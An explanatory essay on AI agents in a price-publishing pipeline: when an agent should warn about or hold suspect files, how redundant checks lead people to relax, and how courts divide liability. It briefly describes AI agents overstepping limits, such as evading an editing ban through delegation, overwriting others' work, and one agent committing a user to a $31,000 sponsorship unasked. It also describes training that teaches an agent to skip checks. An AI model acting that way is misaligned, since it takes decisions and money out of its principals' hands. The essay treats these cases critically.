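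OpenAI published a new version of the Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the new version's five central values is minimising harm, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Publishing a bad file is one of the agent's actions, so the wording gives some support to the anticipation rule, but it does not give the agent authority over the pricing team's work.

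In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The rule on controlling side effects used to be root-level, meaning no user could override it, but users can now do so explicitly. For example, a shop could tell its agent to publish every file immediately without keeping a backup. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although a Claude model answered, when consulted, that it made no practical difference.

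Mowshowitz also quotes a passage about users who might later regret a request, such as one to send an angry email. The model can raise the issue and help the user reflect, but should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. Likewise, the pricing team would very probably agree that a kettle should not cost $3,000, but the agent should not treat that prediction as the team's consent. The agent also should not get around a ban on editing the file by asking a worker agent to do it, since OpenAI now tells its models not to evade restrictions through delegation.

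Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what a principal asks it to do. Anthropic compares this to a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unprompted than for doing so on the client's instructions. An agent that publishes wrong prices as instructed still contributes to the loss, but it would be more to blame if it replaced correct prices with wrong ones unasked, even if it meant to protect the shop.

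Anthropic also has a short list of hard constraints, things Claude must never do, such as help someone create biological weapons capable of mass casualties. These constraints limit Claude's own conduct, so it must never assist a biological attack, but they don't direct it to do whatever would prevent one. Claude can therefore always satisfy every constraint by declining to act. If preventing attacks were the goal, someone with a convincing enough story could persuade Claude that it had to break into a laboratory's computers.

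It would be odd to read into Claude's ordinary work a broader mission to prevent pricing errors by any available means. But Anthropic also wants Claude to care about people other than its principals, so Claude shouldn't use the limits on what it may do as an excuse to ignore a mistake that is about to hurt customers.

A strange instruction can also have a good reason. Anthropic gives the example of an airline that tells Claude not to discuss the weather, perhaps because customers might take its remarks as a forecast of delays. Claude should generally follow such instructions, but give them less benefit of the doubt when they could do more harm. A shop that sells kettles below cost may be trying to attract customers. If one kettle is priced at $6, the agent should probably publish the price and mention it to someone. If every product is priced at a hundredth of what it was last night, a deliberate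 promotion is much less likely and the possible loss is far larger.

### Staying silent and meddling

Some people would call an agent complicit if it saw a likely error and stayed silent. The charge is most convincing when the agent then acts on the error. A publishing agent that notices the $3,000 kettle and publishes the file anyway has helped show customers the wrong price. A stock-counting agent that happens to read the same file has not contributed to the loss, but sending a short message would take it almost no effort, and there seems to be little reason not to send one if the company allows its agents to do so.

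The opposing worry is that a general duty to prevent other parties' errors would let agents interfere with anything. Suppose ten agents can all edit the price file, and each wrongly "corrects" 2% of good files. If their mistakes were independent, they would damage about 18% of good files, or roughly 66 a year. The pricing team could no longer assume that the prices it approved were the prices in the shop. If the agents all misjudged the same files, they would damage fewer files, but several agents might each divide the same prices by 100.

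Anthropic describes a similar trade-off in its own approach. Clear rules make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, but good judgment adapts better to situations that nobody foresaw. Anthropic generally prefers judgment, but thinks that rules make most sense when errors are serious enough for predictability to matter, or when a model's judgment may not be reliable enough. That suggests letting the publishing agent judge whether a price looks wrong, but giving it fixed rules about what to do next. A pipeline's owner can't anticipate every error in a price file, but can easily list what the agent may do when it suspects one.

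The agent that publishes the price file should warn the pricing team and hold the file, without correcting the team's work. This seems to satisfy both sides, because the agent has spoken up and the team still decides what a kettle costs. If the agent sent the warning but published the file a minute later, customers would be no better off. The stock-counting agent has no file to hold, so it has done its part once its warning has reached someone who can act.

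People who worry about meddling could reasonably object that holds make an agent less predictable too. A hold should therefore require a specific reason and a time limit, and the people who depend on the schedule should know the rule in advance.

### When nobody reads the warning

A warning can't prevent a mistake unless someone sees it in time. Anthropic tells Claude that the companies deploying it often don't follow conversations live, and that some automated pipelines have no human user. If the agent just mentions the odd prices in its nightly summary, the pricing team may not find out until customers complain.

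In the price-file example, publishing the file after an alarm carries an expected loss of about $837, from a 17% chance of losing $5,000. If the agent sends a warning and publishes on time unless somebody objects, the expected loss is still about $418 when people respond in time to half of its warnings. Holding the file until somebody answers costs $50. Warning and then publishing would be cheaper only if people responded in time to at least 94% of warnings. The agent should therefore keep holding the file if nobody answers, unless a long delay would cost far more than $50.

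Too many warnings also make people less likely to read them. OpenAI warns that users who are asked to approve trivial actions may get used to approving everything. Most of the nightly check's alarms are false, so the pricing team could easily start to ignore them. A message that a kettle cost $30 last night and costs $3,000 tonight is harder to dismiss than one that reads "possible pricing anomaly", and it takes a few seconds to check. If the team doesn't reply, the agent can contact a principal before the deadline.

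The agent can often avoid running out of time by checking earlier. If it checks when the file arrives at midnight, the pricing team has six hours to respond, but if it waits until 5:55, the team has five minutes and is probably asleep. The agent's best response then is to keep last night's prices in place and leave a message. It still doesn't need to guess the right prices, because the old ones will do for a few hours.

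Sometimes the old file is dangerous too. Suppose tonight's file also removes a heater that the manufacturer has recalled because it can catch fire. Holding the file would leave the heater on sale. If the agent can't reach anyone and can only hold the file or publish it, it should publish, because a kettle listed at $3,000 will lose the shop some sales, but the heater could burn down someone's house.

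It would be better still to take the heater off sale and hold everything else. But the agent would then be choosing which of the pricing team's changes take effect, and under OpenAI's October 2025 rules it could not do that outside its agreed scope, however good the reason. Ships' crews don't face this problem, because they leave port with authority to act under Rule 17. A pipeline's owner can likewise decide in advance that, if nobody answers, the agent may withdraw individual products from sale until 9 a.m. but change nothing else.

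## Whether others take less care when an agent covers for them

Suppose the pricing team's own check catches 90% of its bad files, so the shop publishes one bad file in 2,000 instead of one in 200. The publishing agent then adds a nightly check that catches 80% of the rest, and the rate falls to one in 10,000. When the pricing team hears about this, it drops its own check as no longer worth the trouble. The rate rises to one in 1,000, twice what it was before the agent added its check.

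The pricing team would have to become much less careful before the agent's check left the shop worse off. The shop still benefits as long as the team catches at least half of the bad files.

### A model with two careful parties

Economists have a standard model for accidents that two parties can both help to prevent. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, illustrates it with drivers and cyclists. The aim is to make the total cost as small as possible:

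x + y + p(x, y)L.

Here x is what the driver spends on care, including time and trouble, y is what the cyclist spends, counted the same way, and L is the loss if they collide. The probability of a collision, p(x, y), depends on both people's care. The driver should take more care until an extra dollar's worth would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. The size of that reduction depends on how much care the cyclist takes, so finding the best x requires knowing y.

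In Shavell's example, a collision costs 100, care costs the driver 3 and care costs the cyclist 2.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of a collision | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| Cyclist only | 2 | 12% | 12 | 14 |
| Driver only | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 |
| Both | 5 | 6% | 6 | 11 |

The cyclist's care reduces the expected loss by 3 if the driver is careless and by 4 if the driver is careful, so careful drivers give cyclists more reason to be careful too. By contrast, the pricing team has less reason to check a price file when the publishing agent also checks it, because the team's check then prevents only $4.50 of expected loss per file, compared with $22.50 when it is the only check.

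If the pricing team's check costs $1 per file, both checks are worth having, because the total cost per file is $3.00 with both, $3.50 with only the pricing team's and $6.50 with only the agent's. But if the pricing team's check costs $6, perhaps because somebody has to read the file, the total is $8.00 with both and $6.50 with only the agent's. The pricing team would then be right to stop checking, so it can be sensible to take less care because somebody else is taking more.

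Reduced checking causes trouble when the people who stop don't bear the full cost of the errors they let through. Suppose the check costs $1 per file and the pricing team's budget bears a tenth of any loss. When nobody else is checking, the check saves the team $2.25 per file, so the team does it. Once the agent checks too, the saving falls to $0.45, less than the $1 cost, and the team stops. The company's total cost rises from $3.50 to $6.50 per file, or by about $1,100 a year. The same thing would happen if the team bore any share of the loss between about 4.4%, below which it would never have checked, and 22%, above which it would keep checking.

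### How liability changes each party's care

Shavell uses the model to predict what drivers and cyclists will do under different legal rules.

| Rule | Driver | Cyclist | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver never pays | Careless | Careful | 14 |
| The driver always pays | Careful | Careless | 13 |
| The driver pays unless the cyclist was careless | Careful | Careful | 11 |
| The driver pays only if the driver was careless | Careful | Careful | 11 |

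When the driver always pays, the cyclist gets full compensation and has no reason to take care. This assumes only the bicycle gets damaged, since money rarely makes up for a serious injury. Under the last rule, the driver takes care to avoid paying. The cyclist then has to bear any loss, and so takes care too. The prediction is the same under comparative negligence, because each party expects the other to be careful and would be the only one at fault if careless.

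These predictions assume that courts know how much care is appropriate and can see how much each party took. Shavell points out that a court can't easily find out how often a driver looks in the mirror, so the threat of being found negligent does little to make drivers look more often. A pricing team that skims its files before sending them also leaves little evidence of how carefully it read them, but an automatic check can keep a log.

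Careful people may also do a risky activity more often. In Shavell's model, drivers who escape liability by taking care have no reason to drive less, although even careful driving causes some accidents. A pricing team might likewise keep its check but change prices more often, because the agent makes each change safer. If one bad file in 10,000 still got past the agent, sending five files a day would lead to as many published errors as sending one a day did before the agent's check. If the team sent more than five, the shop would be worse off.

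### Whether people take advantage of cautious cars

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses the game of chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way, to predict how pedestrians would treat self-driving cars. Pedestrians usually give way to cars today, even when they have priority, because they have more to lose and the driver may be drunk or not looking. They have much less to fear from a car that reliably stops. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) imagines a future in which people cross wherever they like, children play basketball in residential streets, and city traffic barely moves.

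The predicted harm is mostly delay, because the cars do stop. The prediction also depends on pedestrians knowing which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* explains. A pricing team likewise has to know about the agent's check before relying on it, though the team would probably find out the first time the agent held a file.

The prediction has some experimental support. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes an online experiment in which people doing a simplified driving task took the right of way from self-driving cars. They repeated this much less often when the car adapted its driving to penalise them.

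Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested 18 drivers on a quiet Dutch road. The drivers repeatedly met the same car with the same professional at the wheel, but on some runs it had a fake sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker. As the car approached, they signalled the last moment at which they would still pull out in front of it. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when they thought it was driving itself. After some drivers heard favourable information about the car, the gap they left when moving back in front of it after overtaking fell from 1.7 seconds to 1.3 seconds.

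But the drivers followed the supposed self-driving car no more closely than the ordinary one. Soni and colleagues suggest that drivers took less care when the other car was behind them and could brake, but kept their distance when they were the ones following. If so, people take less care only where someone else can make up for it. The evidence is weak, though, because the drivers only signalled when they would pull out, and they said that having a person in the test car reassured them.

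Recordings from real traffic are harder to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used data from Waymo's cars to compare 706 occasions when a driver cut in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 when a driver cut in front of a human-driven one. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo's cars and 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. A similar difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds. However, gaps under five metres were rarer in front of Waymo's cars (9.1% against 14.4%).

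Alhuraish and colleagues note that drivers may be exploiting Waymo's caution or may have correctly learned that its cars brake reliably. They cite the higher speed of drivers who cut in front of a Waymo car as evidence of exploitation. But those drivers were typically going about 7 km/h faster than the Waymo car, so they were pulling away from it and needed less room. Waymo's cars also leave larger gaps in front of them, which may affect where people cut in.

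Some drivers become more careful instead. *Sharing the Road* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) also used Waymo's data and found that people followed its cars more closely than other cars at low speeds, but left more room at motorway speeds. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), five of 13 participants said they took the initiative with automated cars and seven said they became more conservative, in some cases because the cars seemed reckless. A simulator study, *Behavioral adaptation of drivers when driving among automated vehicles*, found that over 90% of drivers changed their behaviour, but not all in the same way. In a small pilot by TRL, a British transport research company, most drivers judged gaps much as they would with any car, perhaps because they had met so few self-driving ones.

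Economists have argued about a similar effect for decades. In 1975 Sam Peltzman claimed that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths, because drivers in safer cars took more risks. Other researchers disputed this, and in 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws saved lives, with no significant evidence that drivers became more reckless. People sometimes take less care when they are protected, but this does not always cancel out the benefits of the protection.

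### Sharing a job of watching

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the plants less secure. One failure might defeat all the guards, each guard might leave the work to the others, and managers who felt safer might take bigger risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a security system in *How a System Backfires* (2008), and the results supported two of these three hypotheses.

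In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn suggested further ways hiring more guards might backfire, such as making guards feel less valued, and reported some evidence of these problems at American plants. But extra guards might still do a lot of good. As Bunn says and Sagan accepts, such arguments only show that the number of guards needs careful thought.

*Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical paper, finds that each new person who monitors a system makes all the others try less hard. Adding a person still makes the system more reliable if a small drop in effort makes the work much easier, because each person then relaxes only a little.

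*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which people had to cross-check an automatic system while doing other tasks. People who shared the job with a partner, and expected nobody to assess their individual work, found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the two partners did no better than one person.

If only the pricing team's check lost that much effectiveness, it would catch 67.5% of bad files instead of 90%, and the shop would publish about one bad file in 3,100. That is far worse than the one in 10,000 with both checks at full effectiveness, but better than the one in 2,000 with the pricing team's check alone. If the publishing check also became 25% less effective, the shop would publish about one in 1,540, which is worse than either. An automatic check shouldn't become less effective because a colleague is also checking, which is a good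 reason to have software do one of the two.

Hospitals have long had two people check medicines. Human Reliability's *checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024) cites a 2020 review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than a single check. Part of the reason may be that the checkers take less care, but a second checker who hears the first one's answer is also more likely to agree with it. A publishing agent should therefore compare the prices with its own evidence before it reads a note that the pricing team has approved them.

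### Accepting other people's mistakes on the internet

In 1980, Jon Postel, who edited many early internet standards, advised programmers, in the usual wording, to be "conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". A program should follow the rules strictly when it sends data, but cope with data from programs that don't. Postel was writing about standards that people might reasonably read in different ways, and his advice helped the early internet grow despite imperfect software.

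Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* that tolerating other programs' mistakes too broadly does harm in the long run. The document, RFC 9413, comes from the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees internet standards. When programs quietly accept a mistake, the people responsible have no reason to fix it. Other programmers then have to accept it too, or their software won't work with what is already in use, and eventually the mistake becomes an unofficial part of the standard.

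In one case, some widely used servers dropped a connection if the opening message ended with an empty field. The encryption standard allowed such messages, so the servers were wrong. But the fault was too common for other programmers to ignore, so they had to make sure their own messages never ended that way.

The same could happen to the shop. Suppose the pricing team's new system writes every price in cents, and the publishing agent divides by 100. Customers see the right prices, and nobody tells the pricing team. A year later, a program that prints shelf labels starts to use the same files, so its programmer has to divide by 100 too. If the pricing team then finds the fault and switches to dollars, the website and the labels will both show a $30 kettle at 30 cents.

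Thomson and Schinazi recommend rejecting faulty data and sending an explicit error message to whoever made the mistake. A programmer whose new software fails at once will probably fix it before anyone depends on the fault. This works only if enough other programs are equally strict, and it helps little when nobody can update the faulty software. The document had broad but not unanimous support on the board, because some engineers doubted that the guidance applies everywhere.

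Strictness can also do too much damage. Networks exchange information about the routes that data can take, and the original rules required a network to reset the whole connection if a neighbour sent a malformed update. Many operators withdrew only the affected route instead, and a later standard set out precise rules for doing so. A shop could likewise agree in advance that an absurd price will hold up only the affected product, not the whole file, as long as the pricing team is told.

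### Whether AI agents relax too

An AI agent pays no damages and doesn't find checking tedious, so it may not respond to a second check as a person would. In Luo and colleagues' coding tests, agents were hardly less careful when someone else was already responsible for a problem. But an agent might take less care if told plainly that another agent will catch its mistakes, since language models learn from human writing, including a lot of writing by people who would take less care in that situation.

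A company could test this by counting the pricing agent's mistakes with and without a mention of the publishing agent's check in its instructions.

Training could also teach an agent to rely on others. Suppose a developer rewards the pricing agent whenever the prices on the website are correct. If the publishing agent catches 80% of bad files and someone repairs them before publication, only one bad file in five reduces the pricing agent's reward. The pricing agent might then learn to skip a slow check that would otherwise be worthwhile. The developer could avoid this by scoring the file that the pricing agent sends, before anyone corrects it.

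In most pipelines, the effect probably comes mainly from people's decisions. The pricing team's manager might remove a $1 check to save $365 a year, switch to a cheaper model, or stop reading the files. These people have budgets and limited time, as Shavell's model assumes.

They may also relax without any deliberate calculation. Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* describes a study in which 44 volunteers inspected electronic parts for defects. Some worked alone, while others double-checked parts that a robot had supposedly inspected. According to Gizmodo, those who thought a competent robot had checked the parts found fewer defects. Robohub notes that the volunteers knew they were being watched in a laboratory, and the researchers expect a larger effect on long, routine shifts. Someone who supervises a publishing agent may similarly read a file less closely once the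 agent has approved it.

### Reporting errors to their source

One remedy is for the publishing agent to report every error it catches to the pricing team. The experiments on shared monitoring give some reason to think this would help. When people working in pairs expected feedback on their own performance, each found about as many failures as someone working alone, and the pairs did better than one person. However, they expected to be judged on all their work, whereas the pricing team would hear only about errors that reached the agent and that it noticed.

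With one file a night, such reports would be rare. The agent would catch a bad file about once every seven years if the pricing team's check were working, and about once every eight months if the team had dropped it. Even without the check, there would be nearly a one-in-four chance of a year passing with no report, so the owner might take a long time to notice that the team had stopped checking.

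Reporting every alarm would be worse. While the pricing team's check works, only about one in 50 alarms from the publishing agent's check points to a real error. If the pricing team stopped checking, alarms would rise only from about seven to about nine a year, and nobody would notice the change. Mao and colleagues also found that false reports can lead an agent to break correct work. The publishing agent should tell the pricing team why it is holding a file, but the owner should count the alarm as the team's error only after somebody has confirmed the error.

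Reports might even encourage the pricing team to take less care. If the agent finds each mistake, explains it and suggests the right price, the team has less reason to check its own work. It would have more reason if it had to correct the file itself, or if confirmed errors counted against its record even when the agent caught them before they did harm. When the teams belong to different companies, the contract would have to include such terms.

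The owner can find out much sooner whether the pricing team is still checking by testing the check directly. For example, the owner could run 20 files with known errors through the check without connecting it to the live website. A working check would catch about 18 of them, while a team that had stopped checking would catch none.

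## How comparative negligence divides the loss

Some bad files will get past every check, and someone must bear the loss. Suppose a shop hires an outside company to publish its prices. The shop's pricing team sends a file in which every price is a hundredth of what it should be, the company's AI agent publishes it unchecked, and the shop loses $5,000. The shop wants the company to pay because a simple check would have caught the mistake. The company replies that the shop made the mistake. Courts once had to put the whole loss on one side, but most can now divide it between the two.

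### When one side took the whole loss

In *Butterfield v. Forrester* (1809), the Court of King's Bench refused any compensation to a man who was seriously injured when he rode his horse into a pole. Someone repairing a house in the English town of Derby had put the pole across part of the road. The man had left a pub that evening and was riding as fast as his horse could go. There was enough light to see the pole from 100 yards away, but he didn't notice it. Lord Ellenborough reasoned that one person's fault does not excuse another from taking ordinary care.

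Lawyers trace the rule of contributory negligence to this decision. Under that rule, people whose own carelessness helped cause their injury recover nothing, however small their part in it. The rider had to guard against someone else's mistake, but only one he would have seen if he had been riding sensibly. This duty is no stricter than the reliance rule, which also stops protecting people who have notice. Contributory negligence would be harsh for the shop, though, because the shop would bear the whole $5,000 and the publishing company would owe nothing for skipping a check that would have cost 50 cents.

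Judges soon softened the rule. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), the owner of a donkey had tied its front feet together and left it to graze on a public road. A waggon with three horses came down a slope at what a witness called "a smartish pace", with the driver some way behind the horses, and ran the donkey over. The waggon's owner cited *Butterfield* and argued that nobody can sue when both sides are at fault. The Exchequer judges let the donkey's owner keep an award of 40 shillings because the driver could have avoided the animal with ordinary care. Otherwise, they said, a driver could justify running over a man asleep in the road.

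The doctrine of last clear chance grew from this case. It let careless victims recover in full if the other side had the last real opportunity to avoid the harm. American courts later refined the doctrine to consider whether the victim could still have escaped. When the victim could no longer escape, the other side had to pay if it should have noticed the danger. When the victim could still have escaped by paying attention, the other side had to pay only if it knew about the danger.

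The last agent in a pipeline usually has the last chance to stop an error, so this doctrine would often put the whole loss on whoever runs that agent. The refined version would also give companies a reason to tell their agents not to look for errors, if courts treated whatever an agent noticed as something its company knew. The pricing team could have reread its file at any time before publication, so the agent's company would owe the full $5,000 if the agent saw the strange prices and published them anyway, but nothing if it never looked.

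### Sharing the loss

At about 9 p.m. on 21 November 1968, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of a Los Angeles street to reach a petrol station. A taxi came over a hill at about 30 miles per hour, too fast for the conditions, went through a yellow light and hit the back of her car. The trial judge found that both drivers had been careless, so she received nothing.

The Supreme Court of California's *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975) replaced contributory negligence in that state with comparative negligence, which reduces a careless victim's compensation in proportion to their share of the fault. The judges reasoned that if liability depends on fault, the amount of liability should depend on the amount of fault. They added that many juries were already quietly reducing careless victims' awards instead of denying them compensation, but haphazardly. By then 25 states had passed laws to divide such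 losses, and Florida's highest court had made the change in 1973. A few states, including North Carolina and Virginia, still use contributory negligence.

The court also abolished the doctrine of last clear chance. Once a court can divide the loss, the doctrine only gives careless victims more than their fair share. A jury can still consider that the publishing company had the last opportunity to stop the bad file, but that fact alone no longer decides the case.

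Dividing the loss also makes it easier for a court to say that someone should have guarded against another person's mistake. In the case of the flax beside the railway, a finding of carelessness would have defeated the flax company's whole claim, though Justice McKenna gave other reasons for not finding the company careless. The judges in *Salaam* could find the driver careless and still put only 25% of the blame on him. Some of the older decisions that let people rely on others may therefore partly reflect the harshness of the all-or-nothing rule.

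California adopted the "pure" form of comparative negligence. If the victim's loss is L and the victim's share of the fault is s, the other side pays

(1 − s) × L,

even if the victim was mostly to blame. Under the "modified" form, the victim receives the same amount up to a limit and nothing beyond it. In some states the victim loses the claim on reaching 50% of the fault, and in others only on exceeding 50%. The table shows what the publishing company would owe the shop for a $5,000 loss.

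| Shop's share of the fault | Contributory negligence | Pure | Modified, barred at 50% | Modified, barred above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0 | $4,500 | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| 49% | $0 | $2,550 | $2,550 | $2,550 |
| 50% | $0 | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |
| 51% | $0 | $2,450 | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | $0 | $500 | $0 | $0 |

People who favour the modified form think it wrong for someone who was more at fault to collect from someone who was less at fault. The California judges replied that the modified form keeps the old rule's element of luck and just moves it to a different point, since one percentage point can decide whether a victim gets half of the loss or nothing. In Wisconsin, which had long used the modified form, this cutoff had led to many appeals about whether the two sides were equally to blame.

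### A truck stopped for a snack

In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), the Supreme Court of California considered a much more lopsided division. In February 2004, Hen Horn, a truck driver for Ralphs, stopped beside a freeway to eat. He parked on dirt about 16 feet from the nearest lane, where he could see a sign reading "Emergency Parking Only". Adelelmo Cabral was driving home from work at 70 or 80 miles per hour when his pickup left the road and hit the back of Horn's trailer. Cabral, who was not drunk, died in the crash. An expert for his widow thought he had fallen asleep, while an expert for Ralphs suspected an unknown medical condition.

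The jury put 90% of the fault on Cabral and 10% on Horn. Cabral's widow was due $480,023 as her share of the damages, and a deduction of $4,725 for damage to the truck left her with $475,298. The court's opinion describes the $480,023 as her economic loss alone, but the award matches the jury's division of fault only if that figure is a tenth of her total loss, which would have been about $4.8 million.

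Under contributory negligence, neither side would have received anything, because both drivers were careless. The doctrine of last clear chance would hardly have helped the widow, since Horn had no time to move the truck. Under either modified rule, she would have received nothing because her husband bore more than half of the fault. Ralphs could still have claimed the $4,725.

An appeal court had thrown out the award, holding that Ralphs had no duty to protect people who lose control of their cars. The Supreme Court restored the award. The judges wrote that drivers should stay on the road, but that "common experience shows they do not always do so". They may be sleepy, ill, drunk, distracted or blinded by the sun. California's own highway manual recommended keeping at least 30 feet clear beside a freeway, because about 80% of vehicles that leave the road out of control can recover within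 that distance.

Taking care would not have been much of a burden either. There were truck stops about a mile behind Horn and two or three miles ahead, and Ralphs already told its drivers not to stop beside freeways except in emergencies. An exemption for roadside parking would also have protected someone who left an unlit truck an inch from traffic all night. The judges preferred to let juries decide each case. They did not decide whether this jury was right to find Horn careless, because Ralphs had not challenged that finding.

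Ralphs argued that if the spot was safe enough to stop in for an emergency, it was safe enough to stop in for a snack. The court replied that the danger was the same but the reasons for accepting it were different. An agent's reasons can matter in the same way. Publishing an unchecked file is easier to defend if the purpose is to withdraw a heater that can catch fire than if it is to save half a dollar.

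The sign also makes the case less informative about permission. Ralphs conceded that the police could have ticketed its driver, whereas a publishing agent may have permission to publish every file it receives. Ernest Farrer is a closer comparison because he bore a fifth of the blame even though his pedestrian signal showed "Walk".

California's courts don't hold people liable for every mistake that follows from their carelessness. In an earlier case the judges discussed, a woman left the key in her car, and a thief took the car and injured someone by driving badly. She had no duty to prevent that. The judges treated Horn differently because he had himself put a massive obstacle beside the road. An agent that publishes a bad file is more like Horn, because its own action shows customers the wrong prices.

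Horn, Farrer and the driver in *Salaam* each bore between 10% and 25% of the blame because they should have taken some precaution against an error that was mostly someone else's. A publishing company could likewise have a duty to check the shop's files and still owe only $500 of the $5,000 if it didn't.

Even a small share of the fault can be expensive. Ralphs's 10% came to nearly half a million dollars. Many courts also let a blameless victim collect the full amount from any one of the careless parties, which must then try to recover the others' shares. If wrong product information injured a customer and the company that supplied it had gone bankrupt, the company that published it might have to pay all the damages, even with only 10% of the fault.

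### Who takes the agent's share

Nobody can sue an agent, so a court cannot assign it a share of the loss. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites laws in Idaho and Utah that expressly deny AI legal personhood. The share for the agent's conduct has to go to the developer who built it, the company that deployed it or the user who instructed it. In a price pipeline, the deployer and the user will often be the same company.

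According to *Acting with AI*, a California law approved in October 2025 stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability just by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law does not specify how to divide the loss among these parties.

Courts and tribunals have decided some cases about people's reliance on chatbots. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds. The airline said the correct terms were elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. A professional may have to check more. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court in New York penalised lawyers who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and had kept defending them after others questioned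 whether they existed. A company whose business is publishing prices probably has to check more than the airline's customer but less than the lawyers.

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) expects American courts to treat AI agents as products. If they do, the developer could face a strict product liability claim, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it took reasonable care. A careless deployer might still bear part of the loss, because the Supreme Court of California, in a decision after *Li*, extended comparative negligence to strict product liability.

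The contract between the shop and the publishing company may matter more than any of these rules. Herbosch notes that negligence law sometimes does not cover purely financial losses, which are the only losses most pricing mistakes cause. The contract could make the shop responsible for every error in its own files, or make the publishing company responsible for anything it publishes. It could also limit what the company owes. If the limit were $200 per bad file, the company would expect to pay at most $1 per unchecked file, since one file in 200 is bad. The check costs about $1.50, so the company would save money by skipping it. The shop could prevent this by requiring the check in the contract.

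Such a contract binds only the two companies. An injured customer could usually still sue either of them.

A court dividing the fault would need to know who could have prevented the loss. The agent's log could show when the file arrived, whether the agent opened it, which checks it ran and whether it warned anyone. The agent's instructions could show whether the shop had told it to skip the checks. The pricing team's records could show whether anyone had read the file before sending it.

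Records can also count against the company that keeps them. Ralphs's instruction to its drivers helped the widow because it showed that a company manager thought roadside stops were dangerous. A publishing company that recorded one bad file in 200 would have trouble arguing that it could not have expected another. *Acting with AI* proposes letting courts hold missing logs against whoever controlled them, to remove the temptation to keep poor records.

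### Two proposals for dividing the fault

Herbosch argues that existing negligence law can deal with AI agents after some adjustments. People who did not choose to use an agent, such as a patient whose doctor relied on its reading of a scan, should be able to claim against both the developer and the deployer. The better the deployer understands the agent's limits, the larger its share of the liability should be, which would give developers a reason to explain those limits clearly. The deployer would have to choose an agent suited to the job and supervise it sensibly, but it should not be liable for every error. As under Learned Hand's test, it could omit further precautions whose burden was out of proportion to their benefit.

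Some people benefit from an agent without paying for it, such as cyclists protected by safer self-driving cars. Herbosch therefore suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies might cover part of the harm, so that liability does not discourage companies from building useful systems.

One objection is that a company whose share of the loss grows with its knowledge may prefer not to know. Negligence law partly addresses this, because courts consider what a reasonable company would have found out. Developers could also send deployers long lists of warnings that nobody reads, then argue that the deployers knew about every danger.

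A deeper disagreement is about what anyone can foresee. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent starts several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Mukherjee and Chang argue that the agents' autonomy makes it hard to connect the user's general request to the particular harm. They propose tracing the connection with a diagram that shows what developers, the people who adapted the model, deployers and users each influenced.

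Herbosch thinks the problem of foresight is exaggerated, because the law requires people to foresee only the general kind of harm. *Cabral* supports this, at least on whether a duty exists. Horn did not have to predict that a man would fall asleep at that spot, only that cars sometimes leave the road. Likewise, a publishing company does not need to know which night's file will be bad.

*Acting with AI* accepts that general foresight can establish a duty, but points out that it doesn't tell a court how to divide the fault. It proposes that courts check the record for where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. In one of its examples, reported by the New York Times in March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, or about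 $31,000. Heyneman could not pay that, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

Under the paper's proposal, the developer or deployer might be liable if the agent could make such a commitment without a spending limit or a request for approval. Heyneman would bear a share of the loss if he had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to spend his money.

To decide whether a developer took enough care, the paper proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" with four requirements. The agent must ask for confirmation before any high-risk action. It must show how certain it is and where its information came from. During long tasks, it must keep checking that it is still pursuing the user's goals. Whoever controls the agent's records must keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. The paper argues that judges can check more easily whether a system has these features than whether one of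 its outputs was reasonable.

The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested the standard against real court decisions, and that people may get used to approving everything. The second problem could be serious with the price file. High-risk actions include those that affect other people or involve significant amounts of money, so under a strict reading, somebody would have to approve all 365 files a year to catch about two bad ones. A tired employee would probably click "yes" without opening most of them, and the system would still have the required feature.

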